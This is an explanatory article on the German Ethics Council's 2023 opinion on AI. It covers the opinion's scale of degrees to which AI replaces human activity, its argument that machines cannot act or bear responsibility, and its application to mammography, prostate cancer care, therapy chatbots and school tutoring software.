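# The German Ethics Council's degrees of replacement of human activity by AI

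## How the Council's scheme works

In March 2023 the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent body of experts that advises Germany's government and parliament, published *Mensch und Maschine*, an opinion on artificial intelligence. The opinion sorts uses of AI by how much of a human activity the machine takes over. The Council then judges each use by whether it leaves people more or less able to act and take responsibility for their actions. It applies the scheme to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

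Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked for the opinion in October 2020. Two parliamentary commissions had taken up AI and vocational training, and he wanted a broader ethical treatment of humans and machines to complement their work. The philosopher Judith Simon chaired the working group, and Julian Nida-Rümelin, also a philosopher, was her deputy. According to a footnote in the chapter on schools, the Council had finished the substance of its work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the opinion mentions the chatbot only in passing. Most of the examples are tools built for one job, such as software that reads mammograms or a program that teaches written subtraction.

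The Council uses the scheme to assess how much of an activity a machine takes over, and whose options and authorship this expands or diminishes. Authorship means being the originator of one's own actions and life, guided by reasons and answerable for them. The Council reserves it for humans because it holds that machines have no intentions.

*Humans and Machines* (German Ethics Council, 2023) uses expansion, diminishment and replacement together as an "analytical matrix", in the words of its English summary. Dividing this scheme into two questions, how much of an activity is handed over to machines and how the handover affects people, is an interpretation of the text. Replacement is the end point of handing activities over, while expansion and diminishment are effects on people. The two questions need separate answers because a small handover can do harm and a large one can do good.

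### The degrees and their names

The Council names the degrees in the chapters on medicine and schools. The chapters on public communication and public administration do without them.

| Degree | What the machine takes over | German wording | English summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One segment of the work, such as marking suspicious spots on an X-ray | enge Ersetzung | limited replacement; narrow substitution |
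| Medium | Several connected steps, with a person still in charge | mittlere Ersetzung | moderate replacement |
| Extensive | Most of what the professional did | weitreichende, weite or weitgehende Ersetzung | broad replacement |
| Complete | Everything, with no professional left in the activity | vollständige Ersetzung | fully or completely replacing |

The Council's terms are inconsistent in both languages. The English summary translates *enge Ersetzung* as both "limited replacement" and "narrow substitution", which someone who reads only the summary could easily take for two categories. The Council also doesn't clearly separate extensive from complete replacement. In medicine, it puts systems that "largely" replace staff and systems that replace them altogether under one heading, with therapy chatbots as the example.

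The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) counts supplementing human activity as narrow replacement (*enge Ersetzung*), the lowest degree on its scale. Its third recommendation on schools uses this term for tools that replace or supplement single elements of teaching and learning. One example is a telepresence robot that lets a sick child follow lessons from home, which takes no work away from the teacher. Classing something as a replacement therefore does not in itself mean that the Council objects to it. Paraphrasing the scale as supplementation, partial replacement and full replacement (*Ergänzung, Teilersetzung, Vollersetzung*) is inaccurate because it makes supplementation a stage before replacement.

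In the same recommendation, the Council calls narrow tools "in principle less problematic" than broader ones, but only if they demonstrably expand the abilities, skills or social interaction of the people who use them. For broader tools, the higher the degree of replacement, the stricter the evaluation must be of where the tool is used, under what conditions and to what benefit. The Council thus judges tools by their effects and requires stronger evidence as the degree of replacement rises.

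It is less clear exactly what the scale measures. In the introduction to the medical chapter, it runs from technology that replaces a single segment of a doctor's work, through applications that "accompany and support" several steps, to systems that replace the practitioner. Both the number of steps involved and how much say a person keeps over them vary along this scale, but one can change without the other. On a literal reading, software that only offers suggestions at every stage of a treatment ranks higher than a device that sets one dose on its own, because the software is involved in more steps. Many patients would nevertheless worry more about the device.

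### Expansion and diminishment, and for whom

The second question has more than one answer for any tool, because each tool affects several groups. One example is automated decision-making systems (ADM systems), which are software that makes or prepares decisions about people, such as by computing a loan applicant's risk score.

An official or bank employee who uses the score can gain or lose authorship. The Council welcomes it as a gain when good information gives a human decision a more factual basis. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias, and an employee who simply follows the score is reacting to it rather than acting from their own insight. The applicant becomes the object of a "decision" by software and may have no idea how it was reached. The software's designers determine the options available to everyone else.

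Simon said in the German Ethics Council's press release (2023) that people must identify whose field of action grows and whose opportunities may shrink. This is the most useful part of the scheme because it rules out a common defence of a system, which is that it benefits the office that bought it.

The test has no rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss, but the Council holds that strengthening human authorship is always the goal and that protecting vulnerable or disadvantaged groups deserves particular regard. Chapter 4 of the opinion adds four requirements for any transfer of human activities to AI. The people affected should know how decisions about them are made. Responsibility must clearly lie with somebody, such as the operator. It must be possible to establish that the system does what it is for. Somebody must also monitor for gradual side effects so that they can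 be corrected in time. Beyond that, the Council holds that the right extent of delegation depends on the context, the application and the persons involved. Two careful people could therefore apply the whole test to the same benefits software, agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts.

### Chosen replacement and creeping diminishment

In Chapter 4, the Deutscher Ethikrat also argues that people choose to replace human activity with machines. A company or public authority transfers a task to a machine to cut costs, speed up procedures, make diagnostic evaluation routine or monitor a place in real time. It first has to describe the task in technical terms, so that a system can perform it equally well or "better". The Council keeps the quotation marks because "better" depends on a standard that people may dispute. Choosing to transfer the task is itself an exercise of authorship,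 and the ethical question is how that choice affects other people's possibilities, above all those of the people the system will make decisions about.

Diminishment, by contrast, often creeps in without anyone intending it. The Council describes three routes.

One is dependence, which ranges from individuals who cannot manage without a computer or a car to whole societies that rely on power supplies and data networks. Each transfer of responsibility to decision-support software increases it slightly. An organisation that depends on a system has to keep it running and becomes more vulnerable to breakdowns and hacking.

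Another concern is pressure to adapt. In a trivial sense, anyone who uses a machine adapts to it by following its operating instructions. Digital technology shapes behaviour more subtly, through default settings, search filters and suggestions that people get used to accepting. The worry is that people will gradually come to think and act as the software requires. The Council admits that data hardly support this fear.

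New options can also remove old ones. Many activities now require a smartphone, so people who never adopted one lose options they used to have. The people who benefit from a new option are often not the ones who relied on the old one. Habit also narrows people's options, because after some years with a convenient system they can barely imagine doing without it, even if they once chose it freely.

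The Council says these shifts are hard to detect and prove, and that people may notice them only when it is difficult to turn back. This is a fair reason to watch for them, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. The Council concedes that such uncertainty leaves room for ideology and speculation on all sides.

In the conclusion to the same chapter, the Council writes that deliberate delegation to AI can also diminish authorship. Automation bias can then turn a modest, deliberate replacement into a larger one that nobody decided on. For example, an authority may restrict a system to decision support and make a named official responsible for the outcome. If officials come to follow the system's suggestion every time, the system gradually comes to determine the outcome, even though the degree of replacement has not changed on paper.

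Deskilling, the loss of a professional's skill because a machine now does the task, also contributes to automation bias. Doctors who seldom practise a skill may lose the experience they would need to doubt the machine, and so follow it more readily. To counter automation bias, the Council mentions warning notices and a duty on professionals to give explicit reasons when they adopt the machine's suggestion. Usually, professionals have to explain themselves only when they depart from a recommendation, which makes it easier to agree.

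An accurate classification by degree therefore depends on careful observation of how staff use the software in daily practice. To place its software on the scale, a hospital or welfare office would have to find out how often staff overrule it and whether they are still able to.

### From prediction to action in the operating theatre

The Council uses an example from anaesthesia to show how one degree of replacement merges into the next. It starts with an algorithm that helps anaesthetists by calculating a patient's risk of dying during an operation. Until now, specialists have monitored the patient's vital signs themselves. The algorithm takes over this monitoring and can predict a critical state early, so that the doctor can respond. The Council welcomes this as an expansion of what doctors can do, but it is still a replacement, because a machine now does something that a person did before.

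The Council presents a second step as conceivable, though not as existing practice. The algorithm would both make the prediction and trigger the response, for instance by changing the dose of the anaesthetic or giving additional catecholamines, drugs that support the heart and circulation. Until now, anaesthetists have made these adjustments. Their work might then shift increasingly to tasks before and after the operation, such as explaining the procedure to the patient.

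The Council places the two versions on a continuum, with no sharp line between them, and gives reasons why a use of AI may move along it. Monitoring, diagnosis and treatment are parts of one connected course of action, so a system that handles one part well is an obvious choice for the next. Outside pressure, such as the wish to make complex procedures more efficient, also favours replacing more of the human activity.

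The second question is harder to answer for the later version. A patient might gain from a faster reaction. The anaesthetist would lose the part of the job that calls for quick judgement, and in time might also lose the ability to step in when the system fails, which would also be a loss for the patient. The Council does not say whether the overall effect would be an expansion or a diminishment.

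The example also shows that the upper degrees of the scale are hard to tell apart. The Council rejects the complete replacement of doctors, and replacement in the imagined operation is not complete, because a doctor still talks to the patient beforehand and looks in afterwards. But the machine would make the adjustments during the operation. The degree is medium or extensive depending on whether the activity is taken to be the whole treatment or only the hours under anaesthetic. The scheme has no rule for deciding this, so a hospital could lower the degree assigned by describing the activity more broadly.

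### The slogan and the graded text

In the German Ethics Council's press release, Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist and the Council's chair at the time, presented the opinion with the sentence "AI must not be used to replace people." Read literally, that would rule out most of the applications the opinion discusses, even the vocabulary trainer.

The Council permits a great deal of replacement. In schools, narrow and possibly medium replacement can be compatible with its idea of education. In medicine, it says that all relevant groups of patients should have access to an AI application if careful studies prove it superior to conventional treatment. The Council rejects outright the complete replacement of doctors or teachers, even when there is a shortage of staff.

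Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, said that rules such as "KI darf den Menschen nicht ersetzen" ("AI must not replace humans") sound simple but are far from trivial. She said that one has to look closely at the degrees of replacement and at who is affected and how much. Nida-Rümelin later said that AI tools can replace teachers in some areas, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, provided that the personal relationship between teachers and learners does not suffer.

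The translation causes part of the trouble. *Den Menschen* is singular and can mean the human being as such, who judges and bears responsibility, while "people" sounds more like a promise about jobs. The opinion gives the jobs reading limited support, since the Council says that wider use of AI in medicine must not lead to staff cuts. But the opinion is mostly about activities and segments of activities, and a machine can take over many of these while a person remains responsible for the whole.

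The Council's general recommendations include a more exact version of the slogan, that AI should support human decisions and not replace them, so that responsibility does not become diffuse. This is stricter than the scale of degrees. Under this rule, the anaesthesia algorithm that only predicts would be acceptable, but the one that adjusts the drugs by itself would not, even if it were classed as a medium replacement, which the Council does not reject in medicine as such.

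## Why the Council says machines cannot act or be responsible

The Council wants people to make decisions because it believes only people can be responsible for them. In Chapter 3 of the opinion, it argues that responsibility requires the ability to act, that acting requires intentions, and that machines have none. A hospital or bank can therefore hand a task to a machine, but not the responsibility for it.

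### From intention to responsibility

The Deutscher Ethikrat uses a narrow concept of action (*Handlung*), which it says is common in ethics, law and psychology. People act only when what they do is purposive, intentional and under their control. Someone who sneezes and knocks over a glass has changed something in the world but has not acted. An omission can also be an action if it is intentional, such as deliberately failing to help an injured person.

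The Council bases authorship on people's experience of seeing themselves and others as the originators of events, which it considers universal. Originators can follow principles they have set for themselves, which the Council regards as the basis of autonomy. People who obey an order or keep up a tradition are still authors, provided they can take a position on it by resisting or giving in.

People are responsible for their actions because they can recognise their options, weigh reasons and decide otherwise. They are also responsible for results they did not intend but could have foreseen. For example, a programmer is negligent if their avoidable error causes a self-driving car to injure someone.

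The Council first presents the claim that machines have no intentions as an assumption, from which it concludes that they cannot act in the narrow sense. Two pages later it states as fact that technical artefacts do not bring about changes intentionally. It argues for this later in the chapter, where it rejects the view that a mind is nothing more than a set of functions.

The Council also reserves the word "action" for humans to avoid inflating the concept of an actor and to keep conceptual boundaries clear. This is a practical reason for choosing a vocabulary, and it doesn't show that machines lack intentions. The choice looks even less firmly grounded in a footnote, where the Council says that whether to explain an action by its purpose or its causes depends on the context and is not a matter of truth. Someone who believes in machine agency could agree, and add that purposes sometimes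 explain software rather well.

The Council also infers responsibility too quickly from the ability to act. It writes that if machines could act purposively and with control, they would be capable of responsibility, and people would have to treat them as persons. But it also mentions a debate about whether primates and crows can act in the narrow sense, and nobody today would hold a crow responsible for what it does. The Council's description of a person includes the ability to weigh reasons, which is more than having intentions. Someone could therefore believe that an AI system has intentions and still agree with the Council that it isn't responsible for anything.

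### The five places of responsibility

The Council analyses responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before whom, for what, and under which norm. One of its examples is software that decides on loans. The Council says only that people are responsible for developing and using it in an ethically acceptable way, but the five parts are easy to apply in more detail. Suppose a bank's software turns down an application and no employee looks at the file.

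| Place | The refused loan |
|---|---|
| Who | The bank, the managers who chose the software and the developers who built it |
| To whom | The applicant and others whom the refusal affects, such as the applicant's family |
| Before whom | A court for legal responsibility; other people or one's own conscience for moral responsibility |
| For what | Designing the software, deciding to use it and the refusals that follow |
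| Under which norm | For example, the principle of not harming others or a law against discrimination |

The first row lists several people and organisations, but not the software. The Council calls this multi-actor responsibility and acknowledges that it is hard to divide sensibly, especially when the software seems to operate on its own. It also finds it hard to say exactly who belongs in the second row, and it leaves open who has the authority to settle the last row.

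The formula excludes machines from its first place but does not guarantee that a person fills it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, describe how the place can stay empty. An AI system may cause harm through a long chain of steps that no human specified or anticipated. The developers may then lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, and the users may be too far removed from the decision. The system itself cannot bear legal duties, so responsibility dissipates among the people involved. The Council is right that a bank cannot pass its responsibility to software, but there may still be no one who can be held responsible.

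### The philosophers behind the argument

Nida-Rümelin, the working group's deputy chair, most visibly influenced this chapter, and the opinion cites several of his books. He had also spoken about responsibility for autonomous systems at a 2017 conference of the Deutscher Ethikrat (2017). His philosophy treats reason, freedom and responsibility as inseparable. In his view, a reason counts in favour of an action whether or not the person wants to act on it. If a stranger is bleeding, that is a reason to help, even for someone who would rather walk on. People are free because they can respond to such reasons, and this freedom makes them responsible.

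The Council notes that Harry Frankfurt, unlike some other philosophers, thought people could be responsible without being free to do otherwise. It also considers experiments in which the brain begins to prepare a movement before the person has consciously decided to move. In its view, these findings can be interpreted in several ways and don't refute freedom, because neurons and reasons belong to different levels of description. But the same argument could apply to computers, since it implies that circuits by themselves don't rule out reasons.

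The Council cites Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) on the link between freedom and responsibility. Strawson started from the resentment, gratitude and forgiveness that people show each other. These reactions presuppose that the other person is accountable. When people learn that someone acted under compulsion or during a severe mental illness, they tend to drop their resentment. They may then take an objective attitude and see the person as somebody to manage or treat. The Council holds that nobody could live with this attitude towards everyone, and that no scientific theory could convince people to stop holding each other responsible.

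Strawson's account of responsibility is persuasive about humans, but it gives weak grounds for excluding machines because it starts from how people actually react. The Council observes that people interact with therapy programs as if they were human therapists. If users came to sincerely resent or forgive a program, the Council would need a further argument to show that they were mistaken.

It finds one in John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment that the opinion also cites. Searle was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, complaining and avoiding the cause. On this theory, a computer could have mental states if its internal states played the right roles.

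In the Council's version of the Chinese room thought experiment, a person in a closed room receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person uses a table to find a ready-made answer to each question, then passes it back. People outside may think that the person knows Chinese, but neither the person nor the room as a whole understands it. Somebody who knows Chinese must have prepared the table. The Council concludes that software does not understand meaning or make decisions.

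This version fits today's language models badly, since nobody prepares their answers in advance. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), the old idea that algorithmic systems can only return what people put into them is increasingly out of date. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made entirely novel moves. Searle's original version is harder to dismiss. In it, a person follows rules for manipulating symbols, and Searle argued that following such rules never amounts to understanding, wherever the rules come from. The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. The Council denies that the whole room understands but gives no reason.

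The Council adds an argument from Thomas Nagel, who held that a description of what mental states do leaves out what it is like to have them. A human can study a bat's echolocation without learning how it feels to be a bat. This is a serious objection to functionalism as a complete theory of the mind, but it is less helpful on intentions. A system might pursue a goal without feeling anything, and the dispute is about whether that would count as intending.

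Finally, the Council argues that human reason is embodied. It cites Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who distinguished the living body that feels and moves (*Leib*) from the merely physical body (*Körper*). Through the living body, people acquire know-how they can't fully put into rules and learn to imagine themselves in another person's place. The Council infers from this that machines cannot fully simulate human thinking. It explained in its press statements that it writes *Künstliche Intelligenz* with a capital K, as a proper name, because the features of human intelligence do not carry over to machines (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

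Embodiment may well explain why software can lack a nurse's feel for a patient's condition. It's much less clear that an agent needs a living body to intend something. Enactivists think it does, because they ground agency in the biological organisation of living systems. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts their view with that of the philosopher Christian List, who holds that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware".

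### Agency without responsibility

In Chapter 4, the Council discusses three thinkers who are more willing to call machines agents. It acknowledges that their accounts can conflict with its own theory of action.

Bruno Latour's actor-network theory goes furthest, treating technical objects as actors, or "actants", because they influence what people do. In the loan example, the software, the credit file, the bank's staff and the applicant would all belong to one network. The Council finds the theory useful for noticing effects of technology that a concept centred on human autonomy tends to hide. But the theory describes influence and leaves open how action relates to responsibility.

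The sociologist Werner Rammert proposes a middle way, in which agency is distributed between people and machines and has three levels. Causality is the ability to bring about a change, as the loan software does when its score leads to a refusal. Contingency is the ability to operate differently, which the software also has, since it can approve or refuse. Intentionality is the ability to interpret and steer one's own behaviour. Rammert reserves this level for humans, so only humans can be responsible.

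Luciano Floridi separates moral agency from moral responsibility. In his view, a system needs only interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity to be a moral agent, so it can be the source of a moral wrong without intending anything. Floridi calls such a system accountable but not responsible. Engineers can trace the harm to it and correct it or switch it off, but blaming it would make no sense.

Floridi has kept to this view as AI has advanced. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he now speaks of "artificial agency", which he distinguishes from human intentionality and from mechanical determinism. Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intention. Other philosophers also separate agency from prior intentions. *Characterizing AI Agents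 for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds its way around a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

The Council objects that Floridi does not say who should bear the responsibility that the machine cannot. The Council assigns it to the operator, which intentionally decided to use the system and thereby accepted that agency would be spread across people and software.

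Rammert and Floridi disagree with the Council about the word "act" but not about who is responsible for the result. The Council could widen its use of "action" to include what software does and still hold the bank responsible for the loan. It could not so easily give up the claim that machines lack intentions, which Rammert and Floridi also accept.

### Do AI agents have intentions?

Functionalists reject that claim. For them, an intention is a state that plays a certain role in planning and behaviour. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a standard definition, "choice with commitment", from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent that intends something looks for a way to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. It also distinguishes possible events from actual ones.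 A coding agent that receives a bug report, makes a plan, runs tests and tries another approach when they fail seems to do much of this.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses two other theories under which some AI systems could have beliefs. Under dispositionalism, a system intends something if it is disposed to act in the right ways, so some AI systems could have intentions as well. Under representationalism, what matters is whether the system contains suitable representations. Neither theory requires a living body or conscious experience.

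Several recent works are closer to the Council's view. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers usually explain action by an agent's beliefs and desires, and that AI agents are not known to have any. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) distinguishes intentions from mere objectives. An agent with an intention has committed itself and stops considering options that don't fit, even better ones. It is unclear whether anything in a chatbot's processing amounts to such a commitment.

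*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers an argument by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world, which gives the words a kind of intentionality. "Intentionality" here means being about something, and a sentence can be about Berlin even if its producer intended nothing. The argument therefore doesn't establish the kind of intention the Council has in mind.

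Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Both a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva that swims towards light have a little agency. Current AI agents rank higher, since they form plans and sub-goals, but people still mostly give them their final goals. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing agents have conscious experiences.

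Chai and Railton's point about final goals supports the Council's position more than the Chinese Room argument does. Authorship requires people to set their own principles, and an agent that works out how to book a cinema ticket did not decide that somebody should go to the cinema. But agents get their final goals from outside because of how companies currently build and use them. Chai and Railton add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this.

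Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't ask how that is possible. The Council starts from the opposite assumption and defends it mainly with objections to functionalism that were already decades old by 2023.

Chiappetta and Mahari avoid the metaphysical question by measuring behaviour. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averaging the scores. They estimate that a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with limited oversight would score about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. The score does not imply consciousness or moral agency, and they want more human oversight for systems that score higher. The test has no empirical validation yet, but it shows that regulators could account for goal-directed behaviour without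 treating the system as a person.

The Council is not consistent about how long its claim will hold. In Chapter 4, it says that machines cannot be genuine actors, at least at their present state of development. It refuses to treat them as persons for the foreseeable future. At the end of Chapter 3, it doubts that complex machines could ever have a coherent practice guided by reasons, as humans do. The first claim is the easiest to defend, but it will also become outdated soonest. The Council wrote mostly about tools for single jobs, while companies now use agents that plan, remember and operate other software. Whether these agents have intentions depends on which theory of intention is right, and the Council has not shown that functionalist theories are wrong.

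### Criticism of the opinion

Some of the German press reaction concerned how capable machines are. In March 2023, the German press review Perlentaucher contrasted two columnists. Björn Hayer trusted humans to do far more than machines and welcomed the Council's opinion as part of the legacy of the Enlightenment, whereas Sascha Lobo did not share that trust. Their disagreement mostly doesn't affect the Council's argument, since the Council admits that software already far surpasses people in many areas. A program can predict defaults better than any bank employee and still not be responsible for refusing a loan.

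The philosopher Irina Spiegel makes a deeper criticism, although she writes about AI ethics in general. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) argues that inherited concepts such as autonomy and morality are increasingly inadequate for autonomous agents. Applied to the Council, this argument would also cast doubt on the concept of authorship. The objection is fair when it comes to describing machines, because a vocabulary with only authors and tools is of little use for describing an agent that chooses its own sub-goals. It is less convincing about responsibility, because the applicant who was refused a loan still needs a person or organisation to turn to, and the old concepts work well for identifying one.

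### What could rule out complete replacement

Even if the Council is right that machines have no intentions, this does not rule out replacing people completely. No employee of the bank in the example takes part in the decision, but by the Council's own reasoning the bank is responsible as the operator. An argument for a ban would also need the premise that a person must judge each case. Armin Grunwald, a member of the Council, made a demand of this kind, quoted in the title of his institute's press release: "We insist that people continue to have the final word" (Moosmüller, 2023, *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence*). The demand may be sensible, but it does not follow from the claim that machines have no intentions.

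A decision's effect on the people it concerns is a separate ground for objecting to replacement that doesn't depend on what machines are like inside. An unexplained refusal leaves an applicant equally helpless whether it comes from a program with intentions, a program without them or a secretive employee. But the effect varies from case to case. If software decided faster, gave understandable reasons and made fewer unfair refusals, applicants might gain from the complete replacement of staff. This ground can therefore rule out particular systems, but not complete replacement in general.

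The need for a personal counterpart is a reason against complete replacement, no matter how good the software is or how willing the operator is to pay for its errors. In its recommendations on medicine and schools, the German Ethics Council says that pupils and patients in complex treatment need a human being who deals with them as a person and carries responsibility. Complete replacement removes that human being by definition. This ground applies to fewer cases than the other two, since few people would say that a small loan requires a personal relationship.

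The claim that patients and pupils need a personal counterpart depends partly on the premise about machines. If a machine ever became a person in the Council's sense, it might also qualify as a personal counterpart. The Council would then have to show that patients and pupils need a fellow human, with a body and a life like their own, and it only begins to make that argument in its remarks on embodied reason.

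## Medicine and schools: the degrees applied case by case

In medicine and schools, the Council applies its degrees of replacement to particular tools, from software that reads X-ray images to robot teachers.

### Breast cancer screening

The Council's main example of narrow replacement is software that reads mammograms, the X-rays that radiologists check for early breast tumours. The first programs were not widely used because they raised too many false alarms. Neural networks did better, and commercial products now score how suspicious each image looks, though a radiologist still decides what happens next.

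As evidence of the benefit, the Deutscher Ethikrat reports that AI cut false positives in breast cancer screening (healthy women wrongly flagged) by 5.7 per cent in the US and 1.2 per cent in Britain. Its source, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), gives these figures as absolute reductions, in percentage points. If screening flagged 20 of every 100 healthy women, a cut of 5.7 percentage points would spare almost six of them, compared with about one for a cut of 5.7 per cent. The Council therefore understated the effect. But the study compared the software on its own with radiologists, so it is weak evidence for a tool that assists a doctor.

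Better evidence came after the opinion. In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged the least suspicious images as normal. If a radiologist judged an image harmless but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the spot and prompted a second look.

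After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those working without it found 5.7. Both groups recalled women for further tests at about the same rate (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer.

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some used it for images tagged as normal and switched to another program for the rest. The researchers corrected for this, but random assignment would have been more convincing. Some of the authors worked for Vara. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive, so some women may have had treatment they did not need.

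A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, supports the same conclusion. According to Lund University, the software sorted mammograms by risk, sent them to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that among 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings, with rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

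Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the images tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7 per cent, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. More than half of the women would have had their mammograms read only by software. This could still count as narrow replacement on the Council's scale, because reading a mammogram is one segment of a patient's care. A low degree of replacement therefore does not guarantee that a human looks at the case.

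Nobody has yet shown that a screening programme can safely work this way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, supports AI as a second reader but finds no adequate evidence for replacing radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a British evaluation of Google's software. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32 per cent and raised detection by 17.7 per cent. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed so much from the old ones that its thresholds needed resetting.

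### Prostate cancer

The Council's example of medium replacement is prostate cancer care, where AI can assist at every stage from the first examination to aftercare. During a biopsy, software overlays an earlier MRI scan on the live ultrasound image so that the doctor can aim the needle at a suspicious spot. Other programs analyse microscope images of tissue samples. Doctors may also test treatments on a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient.

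According to the Council, precise biopsies of this kind raised the detection of prostate cancers that need treatment from about 50 to over 90 per cent. The opinion describes AI as part of the method but gives no separate figure for its contribution. The numbers probably come from one of the two studies it cites, a 2017 British trial by Hashim Ahmed and colleagues. In that trial, radiologists read MRI scans without AI and detected 93 per cent of clinically significant cancers, while the standard ultrasound-guided biopsy detected 48 per cent. The improvement therefore seems to come from better imaging. AI may make such scans easier to use, but these figures are not evidence of that.

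The Council also mentions the da Vinci surgical robot, which more than 140 German hospitals use. The surgeon watches a magnified image on a monitor and steers the robot's arms, which make the cuts. The robot extends what the surgeon can see and do but makes none of the decisions. The Council later writes that new AI-controlled robots can independently identify the edges of a tumour more precisely than a human and manoeuvre inside the body, but it cites no study for this. The two kinds of robot belong at different points on the scale, and the discussion of prostate cancer doesn't clearly distinguish them.

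Most of these aids would count as narrow replacement on their own, but together they amount to a medium degree because they accompany the whole treatment. The Council's main worry is that their combined effect could make doctors disappear behind the technology, leaving patients alone with their questions and fears. It therefore expects doctors to need more time for conversation as AI spreads, and it hopes AI will free up some of that time.

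### Therapy with and without a therapist

Psychotherapy is one of the few areas of medicine where the Council thinks software has already largely or completely replaced professionals for some users. The Council is referring to chatbots that anyone can download, most of which offer a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. They ask about symptoms, "diagnose" a condition, suggest exercises and check in regularly.

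The degree of replacement depends on how people use a therapy app. If a therapist assigns it for relaxation exercises or to record symptoms between sessions, the Council counts it as narrow replacement and compares it to the paper questionnaires that therapists have used for decades. If someone uses the same app with no therapist involved, the replacement is extensive. A regulator therefore cannot determine the degree from the software alone, so the Council wants certification to consider whether an app will be used inside or outside an established relationship with a doctor.

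The Council sees benefits in using such apps without supervision. They can reach people who live far from a therapist or who would otherwise get help too late. Some people also feel less shame in front of a machine and tell it more. But many apps lack quality control and have unclear data practices. Most advise suicidal users to call a crisis line but have no connection to emergency services. Some users may believe that a human is answering or become emotionally dependent. People who already get poor care may feel that they are being given an inferior substitute.

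In 2023 the Council found few studies of these effects. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, have since tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating concerns, clearly more than the symptoms of those on the waiting list.

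This supports the argument that a chatbot can be better than nothing. It doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in the comparison group received therapy. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message raised safety concerns. The trial therefore tested something between the two uses the Council describes, and its results may not hold for an app that nobody supervises.

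### From subtraction practice to a robot teacher

The narrowest example in the chapter on schools is Subkraki, a program for practising written subtraction in primary school. It identifies the kind of mistake a child has made and demonstrates the steps on a similar problem. The child then has to find and correct the original error. The Council likes this because the child learns from the mistake and gains confidence.

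Broader tutoring systems can teach more complex material in several subjects. They typically have four parts: a model of the subject, a model of what the pupil knows, a component that selects the next task or hint, and an interface with the pupil. Each part reproduces something a teacher does, so the Council classes them as medium replacement, or as complete replacement if the systems take over the teacher's role.

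The Council uses AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, as its example of a system that could replace a great deal of human teaching. The program holds a conversation with pupils and adapts to their facial expressions and posture. A robot with a face and a natural voice would take this further. The Council warns that pupils may attribute a mind to such a machine, and considers this danger more serious for children and adolescents because they are still developing.

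Developers increasingly design tutoring systems to work alongside teachers. Snappet, which began as a parents' initiative in the Netherlands in 2012, gives primary school pupils exercises that match their progress and reports the results to the teacher. The Council cites a study in 79 primary schools (Faber, Luyten and Visscher 2017), in which pupils who used Snappet did better on a standardised test and were more motivated after five months. The Council does not say how large the gains were. The result supports software that informs a teacher, but it can't show how pupils would fare without one.

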